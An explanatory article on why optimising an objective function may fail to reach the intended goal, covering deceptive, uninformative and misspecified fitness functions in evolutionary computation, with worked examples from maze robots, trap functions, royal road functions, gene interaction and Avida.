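# Objective and objective function: why optimising a measure of a goal may not reach the goal

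## The goal, the score and the search

In optimisation, an objective function is a rule that gives every candidate solution a number, so that a computer can compare candidates and look for better ones. A search program cannot work directly on a goal (or objective) like "the robot should find the exit of the maze". It can only raise or lower a number that stands in for the goal. The two are easy to confuse, and in *To know the objective is not (necessarily) to know the objective function*, Sipper, Urbanowicz and Moore (2018) called this mistake conflating the objective with the objective function. Researchers in evolutionary computation, the field that borrows its search methods from natural selection, have studied one form of it, called deception, since the 1980s.

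People in evolutionary computation call the score fitness, people in reinforcement learning call it reward, and most of machine learning uses a loss, which is a score to minimise. The search procedure is the algorithm that proposes candidates and uses their scores to choose what to try next. The simplest is hill climbing, which starts from some candidate, scores every candidate one small change away, moves to the best of these if it beats the current one, and stops when none does.

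Where hill climbing stops depends on the landscape, which consists of the candidates, the moves that connect them and each candidate's score. The candidate with the best score is the global optimum. A local optimum is a candidate that no single allowed move improves, although better candidates exist elsewhere. A hill climber that reaches one stays there.

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidates at once. It scores each of them, selects parents with a preference for good scores, randomly varies copies of the parents, and repeats the process with the offspring. *Decision Support Systems Using Intelligent Paradigms* writes this loop as $x_{t+1} = s(v(x_t))$, where $x_t$ is the population at time $t$, $v$ is the random variation and $s$ is the selection. Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019), in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, used a fairly standard version in their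 robot experiments. The population held 200 candidates, each a list of 16 numbers. To pick a parent, the program drew five lists at random and took the one with the best score. It usually cut two parents at a random point and swapped the tails (crossover), and with probability 0.4 it replaced one number in a list with a new random value (mutation). The two best lists passed unchanged into the next generation, and a run lasted at most 500 generations.

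Nothing in this loop refers to the goal. Selection compares scores, and variation is random. *Evolutionary Computing* notes that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem that the algorithm contains. What the designer cares about can affect the search only through the score.

A designer needs an objective function to meet two requirements, and a function can meet either one without the other. The candidate with the best score must achieve the goal, and a search that follows the scores must be able to reach that candidate from its actual starting point, using the moves available to it.

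An objective function is deceptive for a given search procedure when improvements in the score lead the search away from the best-scoring candidate. It is uninformative when it scores nearly all candidates alike and so gives the search no direction. It is misspecified when its best-scoring candidate does not achieve the goal.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates deception with the woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but doesn't free them, because they must first be pushed together. *Applying Evolutionary Algorithms Successfully* (2021) illustrates misspecification with the design of a ship. Everyone involved assumes that a ship must float, but if the evaluation doesn't include this requirement, the algorithm may well return designs that are too heavy to float.

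Writing a function that meets both demands is harder than it sounds, as Toffoli (2000) explains in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*. He asks the reader to imagine a fitness function that would evolve a film camera out of assorted materials. To keep selection moving in the right direction throughout the run, the function has to recognise half-finished cameras and reward them in a sensible order. It also has to reject objects that look like a camera but don't quite work. Its author must therefore know what a camera might look like and how somebody could build one, although in theory a description of what a camera does would be enough. The method is attractive because writing the fitness function should take much less knowledge than designing the camera, but Toffoli thinks the more ambitious applications tend not to meet this condition. A camera is too complicated to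 calculate with, but a much smaller example has the same difficulty and can be worked through in numbers.

### A maze of 22 cells

A robot stands at the centre of a grid of five columns and five rows. Cells are labelled (column, row), with row 1 at the bottom, so the robot starts at (3,3). The goal is (3,5), two cells straight up. Walls fill (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4), so the robot has to go round one end of the wall. It can move one cell up, down, left or right at a time. For now, the candidates are the cells, and the search is hill climbing.

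The obvious score is the city-block distance to the goal, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between a cell and (3,5), ignoring walls. Lower is better. A less obvious score is the remaining path length, which is the number of moves the robot still needs to get around the walls and reach the goal. Here are both scores along the shortest route round the left end (the route round the right end is its mirror image).

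| Cell | (3,3) | (2,3) | (1,3) | (1,4) | (1,5) | (2,5) | (3,5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City-block distance | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Remaining path length | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Under city-block distance the start scores 2. Its three open neighbours, (2,3), (4,3) and (3,2), all score 3, so the start is a local optimum and hill climbing stops before the robot moves. Accepting one worsening move doesn't help, because the only improving move from (2,3) leads back to the start. The search has to accept two worsening moves in a row, reaching a score of 4 at (1,3), before moving forward lowers the score.

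Remaining path length has no such trap. Every step of the route lowers it by one, and every open cell except the goal has a neighbour with a shorter remaining path.

Both functions represent the goal correctly, since each has the value 0 at (3,5) and nowhere else. They agree on 13 of the grid's 22 open cells and differ only in the block of nine cells underneath the wall. There, path length is higher because it includes the detour around the wall, which adds two in the outer columns of the block and four in the middle one. These nine are also the only cells from which hill climbing on city-block distance always finishes at (3,3).

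Writing down the path length for a cell requires knowing the shortest way round the wall from that cell, and anyone who knows that has already solved the maze and doesn't need a search. Anyone can count the path lengths on 22 cells, but nobody can do the equivalent for the camera, which is Toffoli's complaint.

Whether a function is deceptive depends on the problem and the search. If the wall is removed, city-block distance equals the remaining path length in every cell, so hill climbing goes straight to the goal. If the wall stays but the robot can jump two cells at a time, (3,5) is one move from (3,3), and the start is no longer a local optimum, even though the formula hasn't changed. This is why the definition of a landscape includes the moves.

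The same grid can show the other two failures. If the exit scores 1 and every other cell scores 0, the best point is right, but 21 of the 22 cells have the same score, so a hill climber at the start has no better-scoring neighbour to move to. If each cell is scored by its row number, because the exit is at the top, all five cells in the top row share the best score, but only one is the exit. A search could end in the corner with a perfect score without reaching the exit, and improving the search would not help.

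### The robots that the experiments search over

The mazes in the published studies look like this grid, but the studies search for a controller that can drive a robot through the maze, not for a path. A controller is the set of rules that turns the robot's sensor readings into movement. Lehman and Stanley state in their 2011 paper that the task is not pathfinding.

The experiment first appeared in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008). Each controller is a small neural network. It takes readings from six rangefinders, which measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and four sensors that indicate the direction of the goal. It outputs two forces, one that turns the robot and one that drives it. The simulator runs the robot for 400 time steps, then measures the distance $d_g$ between the robot's final position and the goal.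 The fitness is $f = b_f - d_g$, where the constant $b_f = 300$ keeps all scores positive.

Sipper and colleagues (2019) replaced the neural network with a list of 16 numbers, which is easier to interpret. Their maze is a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with city-block distance as in the small example. The robot has eight sensors, four for obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. Eight of the numbers in a candidate weight the sensor readings to give a horizontal value, and the other eight weight them to give a vertical value. The signs of these values determine whether the robot steps right or left, and down or up. The score is one divided by the robot's distance from the goal after 300 steps.

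This changes what a "move" is. In the small grid a move takes the robot one cell sideways, but in the experiments it is a mutation, such as a new value for one of the 16 weights, which can alter every decision the robot makes over 300 steps. Two controllers that differ in one number may finish at opposite ends of the maze, and many different controllers finish in the same corner. So a dead end on the map isn't automatically a local optimum of the search, because a lucky mutation could in principle turn a robot that presses against a wall into one that drives round it. We have to run the search to find out whether such mutations are common enough to matter.

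The ranking does carry over. Fitness depends only on where the robot stops. Suppose a controller has half the skill and gets its robot as far as (1,3), at the end of the wall, when time runs out. Its distance is 4. A controller that sits still at the start has a distance of 2, so selection favours it, even though the half-skilled controller may be the better parent for one that reaches the exit (a "stepping stone").

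### The editorial and its argument

Moshe Sipper, Ryan Urbanowicz and Jason Moore, who work on biomedical informatics, published their short editorial in *BioData Mining* in October 2018. It reports no experiment. The maze and the central observation, that an objective function need not reward the stepping stones that lead to the objective, both come from Lehman and Stanley's 2008 paper.

The argument is roughly that an objective function also defines a landscape, often one with many local optima. In the maze, distance to the goal seems the natural choice of function. The robot starts close to the exit in a straight line, so its initial score is fairly good, and it must pass through worse scores to get out. A standard search is built to improve the score, so it will not follow the best route to the goal if that route makes the score worse. Knowing exactly what one wants is therefore not enough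 to decide what to measure. The editorial also mentions a parallel case from the search for interacting genes.

Sipper, Urbanowicz and Moore put the point as a contrast between the "journey" and the "destination". A single fitness value has to grade both: it must identify the finished solution, and it must also pick out the half-built pieces on the way there. Urbanowicz had earlier worked on a method that updates the objective function during training. It reduced overfitting, but one number still had to do both jobs. The editorial's proposal is to take them apart, and to look for a function whose purpose is guidance. For the robot this might combine distance to the goal with distance from the start, distances to the walls and the number of collisions. Since finding such a function is itself a search problem, why not give it to a search algorithm? (The three tried this a year later, with the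 algorithm called SAFE.)

They also restate the problem in terms from Domingos's *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*. A learning program has a representation, which fixes the set of models it could produce, and a procedure for searching that set. The procedure may miss a good model even if the set contains one, particularly if the evaluation function has many local optima. In the maze, some list of 16 weights may well drive the robot to the exit, which would make the solution representable, but a search scored by distance may never find that list, in which case the solution is not learnable with that score. The corresponding term in evolutionary computation is evolvability. The distinction matters to a designer deciding whether to give a larger network to a robot that keeps hitting the same wall. If the small network could already represent a solution, its size was not the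 obstacle.

The editorial distinguishes less carefully between a search that misses the function's best point and a function whose best point is not the goal. Its opening sentence explains "objective" as "goal or global optimum", as though these were the same. In the maze they are, since the exit is both what the designer wants and the point where distance is smallest. But the editorial uses the same name for the maze and for overfitting, which is a case of misspecification. When data are noisy, a program that drives up accuracy on its training examples will fit some of the noise, and the model one wants may score lower on those examples than the one the program settles on. The function's best point is then the wrong model, and making it easier to reach would make the result worse.

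The two call for opposite treatment. Domingos remarks that because the objective function in machine learning is only a proxy for the true goal, a local optimum found by a simple greedy search may be better than the global one. The robot behind the wall fails because it is stuck at a local optimum, but a model that would otherwise overfit might benefit from stopping early at one.

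## Functions that lead the search away from their own best point

David Goldberg introduced the term "deception" in 1987 for a narrower kind of failure than a robot getting stuck behind a wall. He studied genetic algorithms, which are evolutionary algorithms whose candidates are usually strings of 0s and 1s, and he based his definition on a theory of how they find good strings. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993) explains that theory and collects much of the evidence against relying on it too heavily.

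The theory is about schemas, which are patterns such as `1**0`. An asterisk accepts either value, so `1**0` matches every four-bit string that begins with 1 and ends with 0. A schema's order is the number of fixed positions (two here), and its average score is the mean score of all the strings that match it. Each four-bit string matches 16 schemas, so scoring one string gives a little evidence about all 16.

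That evidence builds up much sooner for low-order schemas than for longer ones, because in a random population half the strings match `1***`, a quarter match `11**`, and only one in sixteen is `1111`. According to the building-blocks hypothesis, which goes back to John Holland, genetic algorithms are powerful because selection first multiplies short patterns with high average fitness and crossover then joins them into longer, even better patterns.

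The building-block hypothesis assumes that good short patterns combine into good long ones. Lehman and Stanley summarise Goldberg's definition of a deceptive problem as one in which combining low-order building blocks through crossover doesn't lead to the global optimum. Bethke had already built functions of this kind in his 1980 dissertation, setting the averages by hand so that some short patterns containing the best string had low averages.

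### A trap on four bits

The standard example is the trap function, in which the score depends only on the number of ones. Lobo's *A philosophical essay on life and its connections with genetic algorithms* uses a four-bit version in which 0000 scores 3 and 1111 scores 4. If the strings in between score $3-u$, where $u$ is the number of ones, the score falls to 2, 1 and 0 as the first three ones are added, then rises to 4 with the fourth.

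Eight strings match `0***`. One has no 1s and scores 3, three have one 1 and score 2, three have two 1s and score 1, and one has three 1s and scores 0. The total is 12, so the average is 1.5. The other averages are calculated the same way.

| Fixed positions | All zeros | Average score | All ones | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `0***` | 1.5 | `1***` | 1.125 |
| 2 | `00**` | 2 | `11**` | 1.25 |
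| 3 | `000*` | 2.5 | `111*` | 2 |
| 4 | `0000` | 3 | `1111` | 4 |

Mixed patterns also have lower averages than all-zero patterns (`01**` averages 1), and because the score depends only on the number of ones, the result is the same whichever positions are fixed. All-zero patterns have the best average at every order until all four bits are fixed, when `1111` scores highest. Whitley's *Fundamental Principles of Deception in Genetic Search* (1990), whose terminology Forrest and Mitchell adopt, calls a problem like this fully deceptive, because the patterns with the best averages at all the lower orders lead to the same wrong string. A problem merely "contains deception" if the best pattern in some set of short patterns conflicts with the best among longer patterns that fix the same positions and more.

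Hill climbing also does badly here. It finishes at 1111 if it starts there or at one of the four strings with three ones, and it finishes at 0000 if it starts at any of the other 11 strings.

With four bits, this matters little in practice, because a population of 200 random strings already contains about a dozen copies of the best string, 1111. With 20 bits, let a string with $u$ ones score $19-u$, except that the string of all ones scores 20. Hill climbing then reaches the best string only if it starts there or at one of the 20 strings that differ from it by one bit, which is 21 starting points out of 1,048,576.

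Getting out again is worse. Suppose the search has arrived at all zeros, mutation flips each of the $n$ bits independently with probability $1/n$ (a common setting), and the search rejects anything that scores lower. Every string except all ones scores lower, so the only way out is for all $n$ bits to flip at once. The probability of that is

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^n = n^{-n}.$$

For $n=4$ this is 1 in 256. For $n=20$ it is about $10^{-26}$, and a computer that tried a billion mutations a second would need roughly three billion years on average. Drawing strings at random would take about a million tries, so following the score is far worse than ignoring it on this function.

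A search that accepts worse scores can escape, but on the 20-bit trap it has to take 19 worsening steps in a row before the twentieth improves the score, and selection works against each one. According to Lobo, small changes can always get the search out eventually, but this is likely to take a very long time.

### Is the function at fault, or the search?

Whether the trap function is a bad function depends on the notation, and a very small change is enough to make it a good one. Suppose each four-bit string is the code for some design, and the designer swaps the codes of the designs at 1111 and 0000. Every design keeps its score, but the best design is now at 0000. Strings matching `0***` now average 1.625, against 1 for `1***`, and those matching `000*` average 3, against 1.5 for `111*`. Hill climbing finds the best design from 11 of the 16 strings.

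Changing the moves also works. If the search may also flip all four bits at once, it can go from 0000 straight to 1111, and hill climbing reaches the best string from every starting point. Crossover can make a similar jump. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, give a four-bit function in which 0011 and 1100 both score 5, 1111 scores 9, and two of the strings in between score −11. A hill climber at 0011 has no better neighbour, although it can still reach 1111 through 1011 if it accepts equal scores. A genetic algorithm with both strings in its population can join the first half of 1100 to the second half of 0011 and get 1111 in one step. Louis and Rawlins, in *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception*, define a class of partially deceptive spaces that are easy for genetic algorithms and hard for hill climbers that move at random.

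The order of the bits in the string also matters. Crossover with a single random cut always separates the first bit of a 20-bit string from the last, but separates the first from the second only one time in 19, so bits that work only in combination are more likely to stay together if they are adjacent. Goldberg therefore analysed deception in *Genetic Algorithms and Walsh Functions* by examining how different genetic operators disrupt schemas.

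Deception therefore depends on the encoding as well as on the moves. Malan and Engelbrecht (2013) write in *A survey of techniques for characterising fitness landscapes* that it has meaning only with reference to a particular search algorithm. Forrest and Mitchell call it, strictly speaking, a property of the representation. They warn that although a designer could in principle always re-encode a deceptive problem into one that isn't, finding the right encoding is usually intractable. Swapping 0000 and 1111 was easy only because we already knew which string was best.

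Lehman and Stanley argue that the objective function is at fault when a landscape is rugged, with many local optima, at least if the algorithm's settings are reasonable, and also when it has large flat regions. They think the usual remedies, such as keeping the population diverse, don't fix the underlying problem, and that some functions may mislead the search whatever the algorithm. This last claim is too strong if taken literally, since one extra move lets the search escape the four-bit trap. But a designer usually can't find such a move. Someone evolving the weights of a robot's controller doesn't know which 16 numbers to change together, but can at least try a different score. Looking at the function first is therefore still sound practical advice.

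They also acknowledge using a looser definition than Goldberg's. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) follows them in treating deception as an intuitive name for difficulty. It attributes most difficulty to the fitness function, with poorly designed operators and poorly chosen parameters making it worse.

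The definition of a deceptive problem as one on which reasonable searches fail is not circular in itself, but it becomes circular when someone uses it to explain a failure. "The search failed because the problem is deceptive" would then mean that the search failed because reasonable searches fail. The definition is also too broad, because it includes uninformative functions, which can defeat any reasonable algorithm without leading it anywhere. It also depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". If hill climbing solves the trap once someone adds a move that flips every bit, it is unclear whether hill climbing was reasonable without that move.

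Lehman and Stanley add a second condition, that a deceptive function actively points the wrong way. This condition is the more useful one because it can turn out to be false. If somebody knows a route to the goal, they can check whether the scores get worse along it, as they do on the way round the wall in the small grid. If nobody knows a route, one can keep the encoding and the algorithm fixed and change only the score. If the search reaches the goal with the new score but not with the old one, the old score was the problem for that algorithm. Lehman and Stanley's own maze experiments have roughly this form, with a reward for new behaviour in place of distance. Such a comparison still doesn't show whether the old score misled the search or gave it too little information.

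### Hard problems without deception

By the early 1990s, most theoretical work on the difficulty of genetic search was about deception. According to Lehman and Stanley, Whitley concluded that the only challenging problems are those with some degree of deception. Others, including Grefenstette in *Deception Considered Harmful* (1992), thought the field overrated deception's importance.

One reason for doubt is that the averages in the definition give every string equal weight, but after a few rounds of selection the population is no longer an even sample of the strings. In the four-bit trap, suppose the population contains only the five strings with at least three ones, in equal numbers. The strings that start with 1 now average 1, and the one that starts with 0 scores 0, so selection favours ones. A function that is fully deceptive over the whole space can therefore still lead a particular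 population towards the best point.

A better-documented case against Whitley's conclusion comes from a set of functions Reiko Tanese built for her 1989 dissertation. Each function scores a 32-bit string by adding up 32 terms. In the version Forrest and Mitchell studied, each term adds or subtracts a fixed amount depending on whether the number of ones in eight chosen positions is even or odd. Tanese chose the signs so that every term adds its amount for one known string. The genetic algorithm did badly on all the functions and was beaten by simple hill climbing, even on those with fewer positions per term, which researchers had expected to be fairly easy.

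Forrest and Mitchell repeated the experiment with 20 random functions and a population of 256. On average, the genetic algorithm's best string reached 88% of the maximum and the hill climber's reached 95%. Neither ever found the optimum. Goldberg suspected that "deception or partial deception" caused this. But Forrest and Mitchell proved that for any choice of positions in any Tanese function, however many, some top-scoring pattern contains the global optimum. The functions therefore can't be fully deceptive, although whether they "contain" deception depends on how one treats ties.

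They found two other causes. A pattern that fixes fewer than eight bits leaves at least one position of every term open, so the gains and losses cancel and all such patterns have the same average. The short patterns don't mislead the search, but they don't help it either, and crossover has nothing useful to combine. The more important cause is overlap. Thirty-two terms with eight positions each make 256 places to fill, so in a 32-bit string each bit belongs to eight terms on average, and changing it to suit one term upsets several others. When Forrest and Mitchell spread the same number of terms over 128 bits, which leaves each bit in about two terms, the genetic algorithm found the optimum in 19 runs out of 20. (Hill climbing found it in all 20.)

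The royal road functions approach the question from the other side. Mitchell and colleagues designed them to be as kind to a genetic algorithm as possible. A string has 64 bits in eight blocks of eight. The score is

$$F(x)=\sum_{s} c_s\,\sigma_s(x),$$

where $s$ runs over 15 rewarded patterns, $\sigma_s(x)$ is 1 if the string $x$ matches $s$ and 0 otherwise, and the reward $c_s$ equals the number of bits the pattern fixes. The rewarded patterns are the eight blocks of ones, the four neighbouring pairs of blocks, the two halves and the complete string. All ones score 64 at each of the four levels, 256 in total. Every rewarded pattern contains the best string, so there is no deception.

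The genetic algorithm, with a population of 128 strings, took an average of 590 generations to find the optimum, and 1,022 without crossover. This is consistent with the building-blocks hypothesis. Hill climbing never found the optimum in 50 runs of 256,000 evaluations each, and its highest score was 38% of the maximum. A block with six ones scores no better than a block with none, so hill climbing rarely has a better neighbour to move to.

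The search sped up, to 427 generations, when they removed the rewards for pairs and halves. They had thought of these rewards as stepping stones and expected the search to slow down without them. A reward for real progress can delay the search by letting one string crowd out others that have useful blocks. A string with a completed pair scores 8 + 8 + 16 = 32, while a string with a single block scores 8. Copies of the first string take over the population within a few generations, spreading any zeros in its other blocks. A block that some other string had already completed disappears, and the search has to find it again. Without the extra rewards, the same pair scores only 16, and other strings survive long enough to contribute their blocks.

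Not all hill climbers fail this way. On a closely related royal road function, a climber that flips one random bit at a time, and keeps the result unless the score drops, needed about 6,200 evaluations on average, roughly a tenth as many as the genetic algorithm. It can cross flat stretches where a climber that accepts only improvements stops.

These results contradict Whitley's slogan, unless "some degree of deception" is taken to mean any difficulty at all. Forrest and Mitchell point out that the converse is also false, since genetic algorithms easily solve many deceptive problems, for instance when the deception is slight. They object to calling problems "GA-hard" or "GA-easy" according to whether they contain deception, which they say is "clearly a bad use of terminology". Deception still matters, and it accounts for all of the difficulty of the 20-bit trap.

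They also object to the fixation on the global optimum. Some famous deceptive functions have a second-best optimum almost as good as the global one, and in many applications either would do. In the 20-bit trap, the string of all zeros scores 19 out of a possible 20. Whether that is good enough depends on the goal. A bridge design with 95% of the best possible strength may be fine, but a robot that stops close to the exit on the wrong side of a wall has still failed to get out of the maze.

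### Fitness-distance correlation

If deception in Goldberg's sense doesn't predict difficulty, perhaps something simpler does. Terry Jones and Stephanie Forrest proposed in 1995 to measure how well the score agrees with the real distance to the best point. Take a sample of $m$ candidates, with scores $f_1,\dots,f_m$ and distances $d_1,\dots,d_m$ to the nearest global optimum. For bit strings the usual distance is the number of differing bits. The fitness-distance correlation is

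$$\mathrm{FDC}=\frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(f_i-\bar f)(d_i-\bar d)}{\sigma_F\,\sigma_D},$$

where $\bar f$ and $\bar d$ are the means and $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_D$ the standard deviations. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, so it lies between −1 and 1. When higher scores are better, the ideal is −1, because the score then rises steadily as the distance shrinks. Jones set the boundaries by experiment. A value of −0.15 or below marks a problem as easy and 0.15 or above marks it as misleading. In between, the measure gives little information, and it helps to look at a scatter plot of score against distance.

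The measure works as it should in these three cases. Over all 16 strings, the four-bit trap has a correlation of 0.34, well inside the misleading class. After the designer swaps the codes of 0000 and 1111, the same designs with the same scores have a correlation of −0.57, which is in the easy class. For the 20-bit trap, the correlation rounds to 1.

But Beaudoin, Verel and colleagues (2006) note in *Deceptiveness and Neutrality* that critics have constructed counterexamples on which the measure gives the wrong answer. Suppose 20-bit strings are scored by their number of zeros, except along a narrow ridge. The ridge consists of the 21 strings in which all the ones come first, from all zeros through 1000… and 1100… to all ones. A ridge string with $i$ ones scores $21+i$, so the best string is all ones. Off the ridge, the score rises with distance from the best string, and since only 21 of about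 a million strings are on the ridge, the correlation between score and distance is above 0.99. By this measure, the function is about as misleading as possible. Yet hill climbing solves it from every starting point. It removes ones until it meets the ridge, then follows the ridge to the top, in at most about 40 moves.

On the walled grid, the correlation is misleading in the opposite direction. If we score the grid's 22 open cells by closeness to the exit and measure distance by the number of moves remaining, the correlation is −0.75, well within the "easy" range, but a hill climber at the start never moves. The correlation averages over all the cells, so it doesn't show that the search fails from nine of them, including the robot's starting cell.

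Beaudoin and colleagues also found limits to the measure in their own experiments. They built 16-bit landscapes out of an easy and a deceptive trap function, and varied how many neighbours of a typical string tie with it in score. With few ties, the genetic algorithm did well on the easy landscapes and badly on the deceptive ones. As they added ties, the deceptive landscapes became easier and the easy ones harder, until the algorithm succeeded in about 70% of its runs on both kinds. The correlation gave no information about these success rates, though the scatter plots did. Flat regions therefore don't always make the search harder, since they can also remove some of the misleading slope.

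A more basic limitation is that computing the distances requires knowing the best point. The measure can help to explain a function that has already been solved, or a small test version of it, but a designer can't use it to predict whether a new function will be difficult. Malan and Engelbrecht found the same pattern throughout the literature on predicting difficulty: somebody proposes a measure, and then others, or sometimes the proposers themselves, publish counterexamples. They also cite a proof that no measure which runs in polynomial time can predict difficulty in general, unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. They recommend describing a landscape by several features at once instead of looking for a single number for how hard it is.

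### What "no free lunch" rules out

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s that no search procedure can cope with deception everywhere. Their no-free-lunch theorem applies to procedures that search a finite set of candidates and never score the same one twice. Any two such procedures perform equally well when averaged over all possible objective functions, however one measures performance from the scores they obtain.

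The four-bit trap shows why. The trap and its twin, the version with the swapped codes, give the same scores to 14 of the 16 strings. The trap gives 3 to 0000 and 4 to 1111, and the twin does the reverse. Scores from those 14 strings can't show which function is being searched. Trying 0000 next finds the best string on the twin but not on the trap, and trying 1111 does the opposite. When both functions are equally likely, neither choice is better. Every possible function has partners like this, and over the complete set the gains and losses cancel exactly.

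So no method for overcoming deception, including those that ignore the score, works better than the others on average across all functions. Any method that does better than hill climbing on traps must do worse than it on some other functions.

The theorem doesn't show, as people often assume, that all methods are equally good on mazes or on the problems engineers have. Its result depends on treating every function as equally likely, or at least on a distribution that stays the same when the scores are shuffled among the candidates. Nearly all of the functions in that average are tables of random numbers. For strings of 300 bits, a typical function that gives each string a 0 or a 1 has no description much shorter than a list of $2^{300}$ entries, which no computer could store. The functions people write down are short formulas or simulations, in which similar candidates often have similar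 scores, and a method can exploit that.

The theorem also assumes that the objective function is given. A designer who replaces distance with a better score, or re-encodes the candidates, is using knowledge about the problem, and the theorem doesn't limit how much that can help. In the trap, a designer who knows to check the two extreme strings can do so in two evaluations and avoid the three billion years of searching.

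## Functions that give no signal before the goal is reached

Suppose the designer of the 20-bit trap instead scores the string of all ones 1 and every other string 0. This function no longer misleads a search, but it gives no guidance towards the best string. Textbooks call such a function a needle in a haystack. If nobody knows which string is best, a search that never repeats a string needs about 524,000 evaluations on average, whatever order it tries them in. A hill climber that accepts equal scores wanders at random and needs a little over a million on average. With 300 bits, there would be too many strings for any search to finish.

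Some flat regions are easier to leave than others. Beaudoin and colleagues use the term neutral network for a set of candidates that have the same score and are connected by single moves. A population can drift across the network without lowering its score, and may come within one move of a better candidate. Its best score then stays the same for long periods and rises in short bursts. In the 20-bit haystack, the network has 1,048,575 strings, and only 20 of them are one move from the needle.

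Researchers in evolutionary robotics call this difficulty the bootstrap problem. A run starts with random controllers, and all of them may score zero on a demanding task. Suppose the 16-number controllers from the maze experiments scored 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. If one random controller in a million reached it, all 200 members of the first generation would score zero in 99.98% of runs. When the program drew five candidates to choose a parent, they would tie, and it would pick one arbitrarily. Even 100,000 independent random controllers, about as many as a full run evaluates, would include a successful one less than 10% of the time.

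Designers still choose such functions because they are easy to specify correctly. For example, you can check whether a robot has reached the exit without knowing the route. Toffoli had difficulty deciding how to rank half-finished cameras. A pass/fail test of the finished camera avoids that problem, but the search then has to produce a whole working camera by luck.

### A disease that needs exactly one of two variants

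A function that gives partial credit can still be flat if the parts have no value separately. The editorial *To know the objective is not (necessarily) to know the objective function* describes such a case in genetics, where a search for interacting genes assumes that each gene's separate effect can serve as a stepping stone to the combination. The editorial gives no numbers, but a small example shows how this assumption can fail.

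Suppose half of all people carry variant A, half carry variant B, and the two are independent. People get a disease if they carry exactly one of the two variants (an "exclusive-or").

| Variant A | Variant B | Share of people | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 25% | no |
| absent | present | 25% | yes |
| present | absent | 25% | yes |
| present | present | 25% | no |

Half of the people with A have the disease, and so do half of the people without A. Knowing whether someone has A therefore predicts the disease no better than chance, and the same is true of B, but knowing both predicts it every time. The gains and losses in the Tanese functions cancel in the same way.

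If two of 1,000 genetic variants, A and B, together determine whether a person has a disease but neither predicts it alone, a program that adds one variable at a time, always the one that most improves accuracy, has nothing to guide it to either. In a sample of 1,000 people, chance will make the best-scoring variant predict the disease correctly about 55% of the time, and the probability that this variant is A or B is only 2 in 1,000. If the program happens to include A, adding B raises accuracy to 100%. Testing all 499,500 pairs would find A and B, but for interactions among three variants there are about 166 million combinations to test.

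The tie is exact only if half of the population carries each variant. If only 30% of people carry B, then 70% of those with A have the disease and 30% of those without A do, so A alone predicts correctly 70% of the time. The program picks A first, then B, and the stepping-stone assumption holds. But if 49% carry B, A alone is correct only 51% of the time, and chance variation in a sample of 1,000 would easily hide that one-point advantage over chance. A function can therefore have a slope that a search cannot detect because it has to estimate the scores from limited data.

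The editorial adds that the score can also lead a program to the wrong variants. Variants that accompany the disease without causing it may predict it fairly well on their own, so the program can settle on them and miss the variants that cause it.

### Evolving a logic function with and without simpler rewards

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, tested what happens when a population is rewarded only for reaching the goal. They used Avida, a software platform in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each program, or "digital organism", has a genome made of a sequence of instructions, each one of 26 kinds. Every run began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor with 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Copying errors replaced, inserted or deleted instructions, and each new organism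 took the place of a neighbour or its parent.

The organisms copied themselves, with no outside procedure choosing the parents. Executing instructions took energy, so an organism that got energy faster copied itself sooner. Organisms could increase their energy supply by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. They had to build these functions from nand, the only logical instruction available, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Each function multiplied the energy supply once in an organism's lifetime, by $2^n$ if the function takes at least $n$ nand operations. The simplest functions doubled the supply, and the hardest, EQU ("equals"), which takes five operations, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs 1 wherever two strings agree and 0 wherever they differ. An output with even one of its 32 bits wrong brought no extra energy.

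When all nine functions earned energy, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU earned energy, none of 50 populations did, even though they tried more genomes on average (21.5 million, against 12.2 million). Both numbers are tiny compared with the $5.6 \times 10^{70}$ possible genomes of length 50.

The researchers then withheld the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, in all 36 possible ways, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34%), and at least once under every arrangement, so no single simpler function or pair of them was indispensable. Lenski and colleagues describe 34% as only slightly less than the 46% with all the rewards, and the difference is not statistically significant at the usual level (P = 0.076). But only 50 populations had all the rewards, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of that size.

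Even with all the rewards, no single mutation of the ancestor produces even the simplest function, so the search begins with a flat stretch. Populations could evidently cross this stretch by chance, but not the much longer one that remained when only EQU was rewarded.

Along that longer stretch, organisms could still gain fitness by copying themselves more efficiently. Populations in the EQU-only runs tended to have smaller genomes and faster generations, whereas genomes in the successful runs had usually grown before EQU appeared. Selection for quick copying may therefore have made EQU harder to reach, on top of the effect of the missing rewards, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

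Fitness didn't rise steadily in the successful lineages. In one population that the researchers traced in full, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change. Of those 111 changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The change just before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome. The next mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the new genome, EQU disappeared. In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation immediately before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it. A search that rejects every loss of fitness would have missed these three routes.

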